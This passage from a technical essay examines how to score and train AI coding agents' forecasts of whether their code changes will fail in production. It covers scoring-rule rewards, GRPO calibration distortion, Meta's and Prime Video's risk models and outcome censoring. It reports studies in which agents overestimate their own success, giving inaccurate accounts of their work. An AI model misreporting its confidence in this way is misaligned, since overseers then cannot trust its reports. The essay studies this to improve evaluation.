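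|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% for every change | 0 | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.50 |
| 1% for every change | 0.0016 | 0 | 0.0491 | 0.50 |
| 23% for the riskier group, 3% for the rest | 0 | 0.0036 | 0.0439 | 0.69 |
| 50% for the riskier group, 1% for the rest | 0.0077 | 0.0036 | 0.0516 | 0.69 |

The agent that repeats the base rate has perfect calibration, but an engineer cannot use its forecasts to decide which changes to check. The agent in the last row finds the risky changes but still gets the worst Brier score, because its probabilities are too extreme. This fault is easier to repair. Once enough claims have resolved, a team can read "50%" as 23% and "1%" as 3%, which turns the last row into the one above it. A similar correction cannot separate risky changes from safe ones when an agent gives every change the same number.

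### Five proper rules as training rewards

In theory, then, any strictly proper rule should work. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice matters when the rule is used as the reward for training a language model, in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on yes-or-no questions about news events, such as whether two governments would sign a ceasefire by a given date. The model saw only news from before a cutoff, and the questions resolved 7 to 90 days ahead. The answer was "yes" for 27.0% of the 7,076 training questions and 28.5% of the 965 test questions.

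Each training run used a different rule. Three runs used the log score, the Brier score and the spherical score, which divides the probability given to the outcome by √(p² + (1 − p)²). The other two rules average over cutoffs, as described above. Beta(2,8) puts most of its weight on low cutoffs, with a peak at 12.5%, and Beta(8,8) puts most of it around 50%. Everything else stayed the same, including the starting model, the 200 training steps and the eight attempts per question. Turtel and colleagues then sampled five forecasts for each test question.

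| Reward used in training | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) | Calibration error (lower is better) | AUC (higher is better) | Average tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.1861 | −0.5585 | 0.1099 | 0.7248 | 663 |
| Log | 0.1653 | −0.5132 | 0.0434 | 0.7407 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | −0.5185 | 0.0568 | 0.7511 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | −0.5273 | 0.0538 | 0.7353 | 363 |
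| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | −0.5223 | 0.0449 | 0.7372 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | −0.5536 | 0.0954 | 0.7366 | 2,692 |

The calibration error is the average gap between the forecast probability and the observed frequency across ten probability bins. For comparison, answering 28.5% to every test question would give a Brier score of 0.2038.

Training improved the Brier score under every rule. The Brier-trained model improved on the original by 0.0213 (95% interval 0.0118 to 0.0314). The model trained with Beta(8,8) improved least, by 0.0130 (95% interval 0.0013 to 0.0258). It also kept most of the original calibration error, which is consistent with how little weight Beta(8,8) gives to small probabilities. At a cutoff of 5%, that weight is about 1/35,000 of what equal weighting would give.

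The differences among the other four are harder to interpret, because the main comparison used only one training run per rule. Turtel and colleagues repeated only the log and Brier runs, with three seeds each. Log training then had the better average Brier score (0.1651 against 0.1662), reversing the order in the main comparison, and both rules averaged an AUC of 0.7395. Log training still had the lower calibration error (0.043 against 0.066), and each of its three runs had a better log score than any of the Brier runs.

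Turtel and colleagues found a more stable difference when they used a statistical model to split the errors into bias, lack of information and noise, meaning variation unrelated to the outcome. Across the three seeds, Brier training produced forecasts with more information, while log training produced less bias and less noise. Averaging can remove some noise. Taking the median of five forecasts lowered the Brier-trained model's score from 0.1648 to 0.1610 and the log-trained model's from 0.1653 to 0.1627. A team might therefore prefer Brier training if it can make several forecasts per change, and log training if it acts on a single forecast.

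This is only moderate evidence for a team forecasting failed deployments. The events were five or six times as common as failures that occur 5% of the time, so the experiment hardly tested the range of probabilities where the rules differ most. Turtel and colleagues also did not tune the training settings for each rule. The models wrote answers of very different lengths, so some runs used far more computation than others.

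### Why rules with the same optimum train different forecasters

Under a strictly proper scoring rule, a model gets the best expected score only by reporting its honest probability, but training rarely produces that report. Each update depends on a few attempts and one outcome. Turtel and colleagues used the group-relative advantage, an attempt's reward minus the average reward of its group, to decide which attempts to reinforce.

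Suppose four attempts at the retry change report failure risks of 1%, 5%, 10% and 30%, and the change fails. Under the Brier score their advantages are −0.18, −0.11, −0.01 and +0.31. Under the log score they are −1.83, −0.22, +0.47 and +1.57. The Brier update mainly makes the 30% report more likely, while the log update's largest effect is to make the 1% report less likely. The 10% report becomes slightly less likely under the Brier score but more likely under the log score. Over endless repetitions, the model would learn to report the true risk under either rule. A short run stops well before that, so the resulting model depends on which errors the rule corrected first.

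The model uses the same parameters for every change, so a training update that improves its forecasts for retry logic may worsen those for database code. When the model can't forecast every change accurately, the scoring rule determines which errors remain.

### How the update can spoil a proper rule

Even with a proper rule as the reward, the training algorithm can change what the agent learns. Subtracting the group's average reward is harmless, however. Ye and colleagues prove that when all attempts work from the same evidence, the subtraction shrinks the expected update without changing its direction. In a group of eight, the update shrinks by one eighth.

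Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, also divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If a change has a 5% chance of failing, 5% is the best report under the Brier score. Raising the report slightly from there helps 19 times as much when the change fails as it hurts when the change is sound, but failures are 19 times rarer, so the two effects cancel. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the update from a failure the same size as the update from a success. Failures are still 19 times rarer, so the updates from successes outweigh them and the report drifts below 5%.

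Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, worked out this effect for two outcomes, and Ye and colleagues extended it to any number. In large groups, the update aims at

(q/σ₁) / (q/σ₁ + (1 − q)/σ₀)

instead of q, where σ₁ is the spread of the group's scores if the change fails and σ₀ the spread if it does not. If the attempts cluster around an honest 5%, σ₁ is about 19 times σ₀ and the target is about 0.3%. As the reports fall towards it, the ratio grows and the target falls further.

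Bereket and Leskovec observed this in a small artificial task with 20 categories of question, each with its own true rate. With the division, the model learned to report 1%, the lowest available probability, for every category with a true rate below 50%, and 99% for every category above it. Its calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division. They then trained a language model, Qwen3-4B, to predict the results of gene experiments, and the error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. In both tasks, accuracy (the share of outcomes on the predicted side of 50%) hardly changed, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

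Ye and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, to search the news and forecast events, many with more than two possible outcomes. On their version of the Brier score, which runs from 0 to 2 and where lower is better, the model scored 0.763 with the division and 0.673 without it. Part of the gap arose because 121 of 3,188 answers were unusable with the division, compared with 3 without it, but a significant difference remained when they compared only usable answers. Most of the difference was in reliability, as one would expect if the model still ranked outcomes well but exaggerated their probabilities.

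Another common addition is a penalty for moving away from the reference model, usually the model before training. Engineers use it to prevent strange behaviour. Turtel and colleagues left it out because it makes the agent balance accuracy against staying close to its earlier behaviour.

The size of the distortion depends on how much expected score an honest report gains. Suppose the true risk is 5%, but the reference model writes 1% nine times as often as 5%. If the report is treated as a single choice, the best policy under a penalty of strength β multiplies the reference model's odds of writing 5% rather than 1% by e^(gain/β). With β = 0.01 and the Brier gain of 0.0016, the factor is 1.17, so even a perfectly trained agent would write 1% almost eight times as often as 5%. With the log score's gain of 0.0413, the factor is 62, and the agent would write 5% about seven times as often as 1%.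 Bereket and Leskovec used the log score with a weaker penalty, 0.001, in their gene experiments, and without the division their model stayed well calibrated. For rare failures, a team has much more reason to drop the penalty if it rewards the Brier score than if it rewards the log score.

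## How well do agents and risk models predict failures?

A scoring rule can also grade an agent that was never trained to forecast. Researchers have graded coding agents this way on outcomes that arrive quickly, usually test results. Software companies can check forecasts against records of real production incidents, but those forecasts come from separate risk models rather than from the agent that wrote the code.

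### Agents' estimates of their own success

The most detailed results for coding come from *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, published in February 2026. Three models attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real projects. The average change edits 107 lines in about four files. A second agent, running on the same model, estimated the probability that the attempt would succeed. It gave its estimate before the work began, partway through (at a quarter, half or three quarters), or after the work was finished. Before the work, it saw only the task and the existing code; afterwards, it saw the finished patch. It could read files but could not run the tests. In another version, it was also instructed to look for bugs in the finished patch before giving its estimate.

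| Model (share of tasks solved) | Time of estimate | Mean estimate | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex (35%) | Before the work | 70% | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex (35%) | After the work | 73% | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex (35%) | After a search for bugs | 61% | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (22%) | Before the work | 99% | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (22%) | After the work | 77% | 0.51 | 0.65 |
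| Gemini 3 Pro (22%) | After a search for bugs | 62% | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (27%) | Before the work | 64% | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (27%) | After the work | 61% | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (27%) | After a search for bugs | 47% | 0.64 | 0.26 |

A forecaster that answered 35% for every GPT task would have had a Brier score of 0.23. A constant forecast would also have scored 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude. The agents' own estimates scored worse than these constant forecasts in every row of the table. Their errors were mostly overestimates. For attempts that failed, 62% of the estimates were at least 70%, while for attempts that succeeded, only 11% were below 30%.

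The models were also poor at separating successes from failures. GPT's AUC after the work was 0.58, with a 95% interval of 0.46 to 0.70, which includes the 0.50 expected from random ranking. All three models ranked their attempts slightly better before the work than after it, although they had less information. This difference could be due to chance, because the intervals before the work are also wide (0.50 to 0.75 for GPT, 0.49 to 0.78 for Claude). If it is real, one possible reason is that reading a plausible patch makes an agent more confident. In a task about a browser's dark mode, an agent gave a 45% chance of success at the start because it did not know the exact name of a setting. The reviewing agent gave 82% after seeing a tidy patch, but the patch failed.

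Seeing part of the work didn't help much either. Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which is below its actual success rate, but it fell about as much for attempts that succeeded as for those that failed. A second opinion from another company's model wouldn't have caught the errors, because the models usually made the same ones. Before the work, all three models' estimates were on the same side of 50% for 87% of the tasks, and they were right in only 13% of those cases.

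Asking the agents to look for bugs first lowered their estimates and improved calibration for every model. But GPT's estimates fell by almost the same amount on good patches (11 points) as on bad ones (12 points), so the prompt didn't make it better at telling them apart. Recalibrating GPT's original estimates against observed frequencies cut its calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01, while the bug search cut it only to 0.30. With an AUC of 0.58, though, the recalibrated estimates would mostly be near 35%, which is well calibrated but not very useful. For Gemini and Claude, the bug search lowered estimates more on failing patches, so it may have added information, although neither difference was statistically significant. The bug search also cost about twice as much per task.

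A patch in this study succeeded if it passed a hidden test suite. Nobody merged the patches or watched them in use, so the results bear on "this will not break the deployment" only by analogy. The size of the overconfidence can't carry over. These models failed on 65% to 78% of the tasks, which left room for estimates 40 or 50 points too high. If 5% of merged changes fail, an agent that promises certain success is only 5 points too optimistic. The weak discrimination is more worrying, because a reviewer who has time to inspect ten changes out of a hundred needs a ranking. There is little reason to expect an agent that can't foresee a failed test to be better at foreseeing an overloaded bank.

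### Newer models and other kinds of task

Later studies have also found that models overestimate their success, though not always by as much. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked three models to estimate their chance of completing a command-line task before starting it, and had each model attempt each task 32 times. GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open-weight models on such tasks, overestimated its success by 13 points on one benchmark and by 15 on a harder one. Two small models overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points. On one task, GLM-5.2 and the small model Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen in none.

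Part of GLM-5.2's advantage comes from its high solve rate. It solved 73% of the easier benchmark, so its average estimate could not have been more than 27 points too high. Its Brier score there was 0.21, slightly worse than the score of about 0.20 it would have received for predicting 73% on every task.

A more capable model can be worse calibrated. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) compared a frontier model with a 32-billion-parameter model on the same questions. The frontier model succeeded more often (71.7% against 65.7%) but had about twice the calibration error (0.248 against 0.125). In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), GPT-5.1's confidence exceeded its success rate on all five benchmarks, with calibration errors from 0.24 to 0.66. More elaborate instructions about uncertainty also slightly reduced the average success rate across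 five models in that study, from 28.6% to 27.0%.

Agents can distinguish their successes from their failures well in some settings. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, had five open-weight models search the web for answers to difficult questions and state their confidence at every step. Confidence at the last step separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUC of 0.85. Halfway through, no signal they tested had an average AUC above 0.60. Li and colleagues attribute this to agents changing direction, since an agent may be sure of a lead that it later abandons, or doubtful just before it finds a better one.

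The gap between that 0.85 and the 0.58 for coding does not show that agents judge research better than code, because an AUC that pools many tasks also compares successes and failures on different tasks. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) points out that a successful attempt may then get the higher confidence merely because its task was easy. Comparing good and bad attempts at the same task removes this effect. The pooled measure is still useful when a reviewer is choosing which of a hundred different changes to inspect, since knowing that some tasks are harder helps with that choice. A reviewer choosing between two versions of the retry change needs the same-task measure, which tests whether the agent can tell which one is worse.

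### Meta's Diff Risk Score

Risk models learn from a company's past failures rather than relying on an agent's confidence in its own work. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes Meta's Diff Risk Score, which ranks proposed changes, called diffs, by their chance of causing a severe incident. Meta used to stop all changes during periods such as the Christmas season, when traffic is high and few engineers are at work. The score lets the company hold back only the riskiest changes.

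The best version was a 13-billion-parameter language model already trained on Meta's code and past changes. Abreu and colleagues fine-tuned it on examples containing a change's title, test plan and code, followed by a 1 if the change had caused a severe incident and a 0 if it had not. For a new change, the risk score is the probability the model assigns to "1". The labels were unusually good because Meta's experts review every severe incident and identify its cause, which avoids having to guess the cause by tracing bug fixes back through old lines of code.

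Abreu and colleagues trained the model on changes up to May 2023 and tested it on 181,052 changes from July to October of that year. Of these, 305 (0.17%) caused a severe incident. The table shows the share of those incidents that Meta would have caught by holding back the riskiest changes.

| Method | Riskiest 5% held back | Riskiest 10% | Riskiest 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 5% | 10% | 50% |
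| Logistic regression on about a dozen features | 18.7% | 27.9% | 84.6% |
| Language model without fine-tuning on incidents | 12.1% | 22.6% | 75.7% |
| Language model with fine-tuning on incidents | 26.2% | 42.3% | 88.5% |

The logistic regression used simple facts, such as how many files a change touched, how much experience its author had and whether the same files had caused incidents before. It beat the language model until that model was fine-tuned on incidents. Every tested change came after the training data, so this was a fair test of forecasting. The fine-tuned model also did well on changes from a part of Meta it had not trained on, where the 10% of changes it rated riskiest accounted for 39.4% of 160 severe incidents.

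The ranking is useful, but most changes with high scores do not fail. To catch 129 incidents, Meta would have had to hold back about 18,100 changes. The failure rate was 0.7% among those changes and 0.1% among the rest.

The raw score also can't be read as a probability. Because incidents are so rare, Abreu and colleagues adjusted the training data to contain one failing change for every five sound ones. A model that learned those proportions would give the average change a risk of about 17%, roughly a hundred times the actual rate of 0.17%. This doesn't matter if Meta only wants to rank changes, and recalibration could correct it. Without recalibration, though, the model would get a worse Brier score than a forecaster that always answered 0.17%.

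Engineers also want to know what to do about a high score. In *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026), a larger model of the same kind highlighted the blocks of code it had weighted most heavily when scoring a change. Experts had marked the lines that caused past outages, and the top two blocks included at least one of those lines in 53.85% of cases. These blocks made up 26.28% of the changed lines on average, so the highlights were better than chance but missed nearly half of the faults.

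When Meta added the highlights to its review tool, 48 of the first 55 responses from engineers were negative. Some complained that the tool highlighted test files and boilerplate. Liu and colleagues acknowledge a more serious problem, which is that a model may give weight to a line because it makes the change look safe. An engineer who sees the retry limit highlighted can't tell whether three retries raised or lowered the model's estimate of risk.

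### RADAR and the problem of easy cases

Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe a system that uses the Diff Risk Score to decide which changes can skip human review. The system, RADAR, handles changes by people and by machines, with stricter limits for people. One important source is an AI tool that follows runbooks, which are stored prompts for one kind of job, such as deleting unused code. A change from a runbook has to pass several checks:

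1. The runbook must have a clean record over the past 60 days, with no production incidents, few reverts and enough merged changes to judge by.
2. The Diff Risk Score must place the change among the safest 20%, or the safest 50% if Meta has put the runbook on a list of trusted ones.
3. A language model reads the code. It must find only safe kinds of edit and report a confidence of at least 8 out of 10.

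The 60-day record is for the runbook, not the individual change. It works like a base rate, in that the system treats the next deletion of unused code as safe because the previous ones did no harm.

By May 2026, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. Changes that it reviewed had a third of the revert rate of other changes and a fiftieth of the incident rate. These are good results for a company that wants to save its reviewers' time, but they don't measure forecasting skill, because RADAR selects low-risk changes. If a company automatically merged every edit to a code comment and sent everything else to a person, the automatic merges would almost never cause an incident, even though nobody had forecast the effects of any particular change.

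RADAR's entry rules have some of this effect. For example, they exclude code that falls under financial-reporting law and let some purely mechanical edits through without a risk score. The older test of the Diff Risk Score gives a rough idea of how much the score itself could contribute. In that test, the safest half of the changes contained 11.5% of the severe incidents and the riskiest half 88.5%, a ratio of about one to eight. If the score works about as well today, much of the difference between an eighth and a fiftieth comes from the other checks and from the kind of work that RADAR accepts.

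The ratios may also look slightly better than they should because Adams and colleagues count failures out of all reviewed changes, including some 200,000 that RADAR did not merge. People may have merged many of those, but any they abandoned could not have caused an incident.

Measuring skill would require comparing failure rates among similar changes. Meta could check whether changes with a confidence of 8 failed more often than those with a 10, or whether changes that RADAR turned down but people merged unaltered failed more often than those it approved. Adams and colleagues give no such breakdown, and they warn that Meta did not assign changes to RADAR at random. They report that the ratios stayed low after Meta relaxed a risk threshold from the safest 25% to the safest 50%. This is mildly reassuring about the wider limit, but other rules were changing in the same period.

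### Prime Video's classifier

Engineers at Prime Video, Amazon's streaming service, freeze all deployments during major live events, even though only about 5% of changes cause incidents. In *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, Kurup, Vyas and colleagues (2026) tried to identify that 5% from the code alone. The language model Claude Sonnet 3.7 measured properties of each change, such as the depth of nested code, and other programs counted violations of coding style. XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, used 28 such features to classify each change as risky or safe.

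The data consisted of 149 changes that had caused incidents and 2,831 that had not. Kurup and colleagues compared XGBoost with language models that read each change and classified it directly. The newer language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, received the code, its description, the extracted features and some business context. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the reported precision and recall.

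| Classifier | Precision | Recall | Risky changes caught (of 149) | False alarms (of 2,831) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.926 | 0.788 | 117 | 9 |
| Sonnet 4.5 with six labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.779 | 116 | 623 |
| Sonnet 4.5 without examples | 0.135 | 0.792 | 118 | 756 |
| Logistic regression | 0.116 | 0.199 | 30 | 226 |

Sonnet 4.5 caught as many risky changes as XGBoost but raised about 70 times as many false alarms. XGBoost was trained on about 134 risky changes in each round of testing, while Sonnet was shown three at most. The comparison is therefore a better guide to what happens when a team simply asks a general-purpose model whether a change is safe than to how well language models can predict failures. At Meta, too, a language model did worse than a simple method before it was trained on past incidents and better afterwards.

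XGBoost's scores are remarkably high, but it may not perform as well in use. Kurup and colleagues tested by cross-validation, which splits the data at random, so the classifier could be trained on later changes and tested on earlier ones. Using only style violations and the type of change, it still reached a precision of 0.759 and a recall of 0.737. Style violations such as untidy spacing and names rarely cause outages in a video service, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise the packages or teams that the risky examples came from. On public data from Apache projects, where the labels came from bugs found after release, precision fell to 0.689 while recall rose to 0.875. Kurup and colleagues next plan to run the classifier silently during live events, which will be a much better test.

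Precision also depends on how common failures are. XGBoost raised false alarms on about 0.3% of the safe changes. If it had the same error rates at Meta, where 0.17% of changes caused a severe incident, only about 29% of its warnings would be right.

### Has anyone scored an agent's own claims about production?

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have recorded coding agents' predictions about their own changes in production and scored those predictions against what later happened. A few studies have come close.

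*Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compared confidence scores for agents' real pull requests with the results of a program that flags edits likely to break other code, such as the removal of a public function. Nearly all of the pull requests (99.9%) had scores of 8, 9 or 10 out of 10. The program flagged 3.94% of the edited files at a score of 8, 3.96% at 9 and 3.16% at 10, so the rate was almost the same at 8 and 9 and about a fifth lower at 10. But the paper does not explain where the scores came from or what they measured, so they may not be the agents' forecasts. The program also didn't check whether any code had actually broken.

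Qi and colleagues tested whether agents' performance fixes delivered the promised speed, but those promises concerned the code as it stood and came without probabilities. Other studies have real outcomes but no forecasts. Kraishan reported 90-day revert rates, and *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) looked for later fixes to 4,505 merged pull requests by agents. Human judges and a language model confirmed that each fix repaired a problem the original change had introduced. Within 30 days, 4.5% of the pull requests had received such a fix. Codex had the highest rate of the five agents, at 5.5%, although Kraishan found that its changes were the least likely to be reverted.

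Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also compared the changes that later needed a fix with those that didn't, using information available at the time of merging. Overall, the two groups looked almost the same. Within a single project, however, a pull request with ten times as many commits had about six times the odds of needing a fix, so even the number of commits might help an agent predict which changes will need one.

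Researchers can't simply add the missing forecasts to these datasets now. The pull requests date from late 2024 to July 2025, and a newer model's training data may include the later fixes and reverts. If it does, the model would partly be recalling the outcomes instead of predicting them.

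## How long must one wait for a verdict?

On 12 November 2026, Outlook, Teams and many other Microsoft 365 services stopped working. According to the Associated Press's *Microsoft says services fully restored after hourslong global outage* (2026), users in more than 70 countries and territories reported problems. The disruption lasted almost 24 hours and stemmed from a change Microsoft had made in July.

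In its final report of 20 November, Microsoft (2026) traced the outage to a latent defect in Windows on its network gateways, the servers that carry traffic to its email system. The defect caused problems only when planned maintenance had reduced capacity, Teams traffic had moved to the same gateways and North American use was at its peak. Microsoft regards that combination as normal, and without the defect the servers would have handled the load.

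The July change was a fix for an earlier problem. Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026) quotes Microsoft's preliminary report that the update had run worldwide for more than three months "without impact". Load tests had missed the defect because engineers ran them on weaker machines. According to Constantin's *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (2026), the defect made processes compete for the same locked resource, and this competition is worse on machines with more processor cores. When one server stopped responding, its traffic moved to the next. Within two hours more than 80% of the gateway servers were unresponsive.

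Microsoft said AI agents had nothing to do with the outage, so the case is not evidence of how well agents write code. But an agent's forecast would have had the same problem. Suppose an agent had given the July change a 5% chance of failing within 90 days. Even if engineers had merged it on 31 July, the window would have closed on 29 October with y = 0, two weeks before the outage.

Finding the cause also took time. On 13 November, Microsoft blamed an earlier network capacity upgrade, in a statement reproduced in Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365* (2026). Two days later it named the July fix as the cause. The preliminary report attributed the missing capacity, nearly 14% of the gateway servers, to an "unrelated issue", which the final report described as planned maintenance.

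The forecast for the retry change needs a rule for such delays. As worded, it includes a production incident only if someone names the change as a cause within 90 days. If the service failed on 30 May and the review appeared on 7 June, the forecast would count as correct. A team could instead include any incident that begins within the window, and wait a few more weeks for the reviews before scoring the forecast.

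### Verification latency

Researchers who train models on streaming data call the wait for a label "verification latency". *Stream-based Active Learning with Verification Latency in Non-stationary Environments* (2022) distinguishes null latency, where the label arrives at once, from intermediate latency, where it arrives after a finite delay, and extreme latency, where it never arrives. Hidden tests give a coding agent almost null latency. The forecast for the retry change has intermediate latency, and a defect that nobody finds has extreme latency. The paper also criticises earlier work for assuming a fixed delay that is known in advance. For the retry change, a success always takes 90 days to confirm but a failure can come on any day, so the assumption holds only for successes.

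The best evidence on how long bugs stay hidden comes from just-in-time defect prediction, which estimates, when a programmer submits a commit, whether it will turn out to contain a bug. *Detecting Concept Drift for the reliability prediction of Software Defects* (Chitsazian, Sedighian Kashi and Nikanjam, 2023) reports that Cabral, Minku and colleagues (2019) found that people took from one day to over 11 years to discover such bugs, with medians typically near or below 90 days. Cabral and colleagues considered a 90-day wait a good compromise.

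A 90-day wait is a compromise. Where the median time to discover a bug is also 90 days, the wait misses half of the bugs that people eventually find. The medians are probably too low, because nobody can measure the delay of a bug that is still undiscovered. For example, Sahar, Bangash and colleagues (2022), in *IRJIT*, used data that Cabral and colleagues had extracted from ten open-source projects, with histories ending between November 2017 and January 2018. A bug introduced in October 2017 could appear in those data only if someone found it within about three months.

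Sahar and colleagues built a defect predictor that handles the delay as follows:

1. A new commit enters a queue without a label.
2. If someone links a bug to it within 90 days, the program labels it buggy immediately and learns from it.
3. If 90 days pass without a bug, the program labels it clean and learns from that.
4. If a bug turns up later, the program changes the label to buggy and learns from the correction.

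The last step makes sense for a program that is learning to recognise faulty code, but it would be a mistake when scoring the retry forecast, which covered only the first 90 days. A failure on day 120 leaves y = 0, however bad the code was. An agent trained only on 90-day forecasts therefore gets no reward for foreseeing a defect like Microsoft's. A team that worries about such defects should ask for a second forecast with a longer window, perhaps a year, and accept that it will take longer to score.

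### Choosing a waiting time

An invented example shows what a team gains by waiting. Suppose 100 of 1,000 merged changes contain a defect, and the time until someone discovers it follows an exponential distribution with a median of 60 days. "Exponential" means that a defect which is still hidden has the same chance of discovery every day, no matter how long it has been there. Half of the defects are then still hidden after 60 days and a quarter after 120. In general, the hidden share after t days is

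S(t) = 2^(−t/60).

| Days since merging | Defects found (of 100) | Chance that a change with no failure so far hides a defect | Chance that the defect exists and appears by day 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10% | 6.5% |
| 30 | 29 | 7.3% | 3.6% |
| 60 | 50 | 5.3% | 1.5% |
| 90 | 65 | 3.8% | 0 |
| 180 | 88 | 1.4% | – |
| 365 | 99 | 0.2% | – |

If the team labels every change on day 30, it will call 71 of the 100 defective changes clean, compared with 35 if it waits until day 90. The share of "clean" labels that are wrong, shown in the third column, falls from 7.3% to 3.8%.

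These errors all make bad changes look clean, because they come from defects that nobody has found yet. *Noisy Label Learning for Security Defects* (2022) describes the same bias in data on Firefox vulnerabilities. Earlier researchers had recommended using data from a later date, when people have found more of the defects. A uniform correction to the labels probably isn't enough, because the hidden vulnerabilities did not seem to be randomly distributed among the files. If overload bugs take longer to surface than spelling mistakes in a setting's name, an agent trained on 30-day labels will learn to rate the kind of code that causes overloads as safe.

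Waiting longer also has a drawback, because code, programmers and tools change in the meantime. Sahar and colleagues cite a study of two large projects in which defect-prediction models typically lost their predictive power after a year. They also report that one model, trained once on the first tenth of a project's history, made markedly worse predictions over time. With a one-year wait, the newest labelled example would already be a year old, which is about as long as the models in the two-project study stayed useful.

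A researcher can accidentally leave this delay out of a test. If the test trains a defect predictor on the previous week's commits, using labels that people only worked out months later, the predictor has information that no real team would have had at the time. Sahar and colleagues cite earlier work which found that ignoring the delay can give false estimates of performance.

The waiting time also affects comparisons between studies. If discovery followed the curve above, the 30-day fix rate of 4.5% that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues reported would rise to about 10% at 90 days, even though the code was the same.

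### What does a month without a failure tell us?

An engineer who merged the retry change on 3 March may want to know on 2 April how worried to be. Bayes' rule gives the answer. If the chance of a defect was 10% at the start, then after t days without a failure it is

0.10 × S(t) / (0.10 × S(t) + 0.90).

After 30 days, S(t) is 0.707 and the chance that the change has a hidden defect is 0.0707/0.9707, or 7.3%. After 90 days, S(t) is 0.354 and the chance is 3.8%. A month with no visible defect is only mild evidence that the change is sound, because most defects would stay hidden that long.

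The last column of the table gives the chance that the 90-day claim will still resolve as a failure. It falls to zero on day 90 because the window closes, even though the chance of a hidden defect is still 3.8%. The forecast is settled on 1 June, but the engineer can't conclude from this that the payment service is safe.

Even 3.8% is probably too low for retry logic. The exponential curve treats all days alike, but Microsoft's July change ran for more than three months during which the defect had almost no chance to appear. Suppose half of the defects behave as in the table, while the other half need a rare event that occurs once a year on average. After 90 quiet days, the chance of a hidden defect is then 5.9% instead of 3.8%. The retry change makes a difference mainly when the bank's system is failing, so counting the hours of failure would be more informative than counting calendar days.

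### Why early scores are biased

Statisticians call an observation censored when they know only that an event hasn't happened yet. Every forecast about a merged change starts out censored and stays that way until a failure occurs or the forecast's window closes.

Suppose a team merges 1,000 changes on one day, each with a 5% chance of failing within 90 days, and scores the agent on day 30. If the failures are spread over the window as in the example above, about 23 of the eventual 50 have happened, and the other 977 claims are still open. If the team scores only the settled claims, every one it scores is a failure. The agent would learn to predict that everything will fail, as it would if the company looked at forecasts only in incident reviews.

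The team might try to fix this by counting open claims as successes. It would then see 23 failures in 1,000 changes, and an agent would get the best expected score by reporting a 2.3% risk of failure, less than half the true risk.

The bias persists after some windows have closed. Suppose instead that the agent merges ten changes a day for 120 days, again with a 5% risk each. By day 120, the windows of the first 300 changes have closed, with 15 failures and 285 successes. Of the 900 later changes, about 26 have already failed and the rest are open. The 326 settled claims therefore include 41 failures, an apparent failure rate of 13%. This error is harder to notice than a rate of 100%, because 13% is believable and the data contain many successes.

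### Scoring whole cohorts

The simplest remedy is to group changes by merge date and score each group only when all its windows have closed. Changes merged between 2 and 8 March would be scored after 6 June, including any that failed on their first day. In the example with ten changes a day, the team would score only the first 300 on day 120 and find the correct rate of 5%. Engineers can investigate an early failure straight away, but they shouldn't feed it to the training system until the successes from the same week are ready.

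This method assumes nothing about when failures happen, but it does assume that the changes from three months ago resemble the ones the agent is making now and that the records are complete. If failing projects are more likely to be deleted, for instance, the surviving records will make the agent's work look safer than it is, and waiting won't help. If a team can wait that long, I expect few good reasons to choose a more complicated method for the final score.

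### Forecasting a survival curve

The agent could also forecast a survival curve, which gives the probability that a change will still be free of failure on each day after merging. For the retry change, the agent might write 99.4% for day 7, 97.7% for day 30 and 95% for day 90. Each point has its own window, so the team can score every change's day-7 forecast a week after it merges, its day-30 forecast after a month, and so on. The Brier and log scores apply to each point just as they do to a single forecast.

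Evaluators should score each point at the same age for every change. If a change fails on day 5, its day-90 forecast is already known to be wrong, but scoring it on day 5 would bring back the bias towards failures.

The log score can also be applied to a claim that is still open, based on the outcome so far. On day 30, a change that hasn't failed scores the logarithm of the probability the agent gave to its surviving that long, ln 0.977, or −0.02. A change that failed between day 7 and day 30 scores the logarithm of the probability the agent gave to failure in that period, ln 0.017, or about −4.1. Honest forecasts still get the best expected score, provided that the team doesn't stop watching some changes for reasons connected with their risk. Losing track of a service because its owners abandoned it after a string of errors would violate this condition. Having only 30 days of data because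 a change was merged recently is harmless, unless recent changes are more or less risky than the agent could tell.

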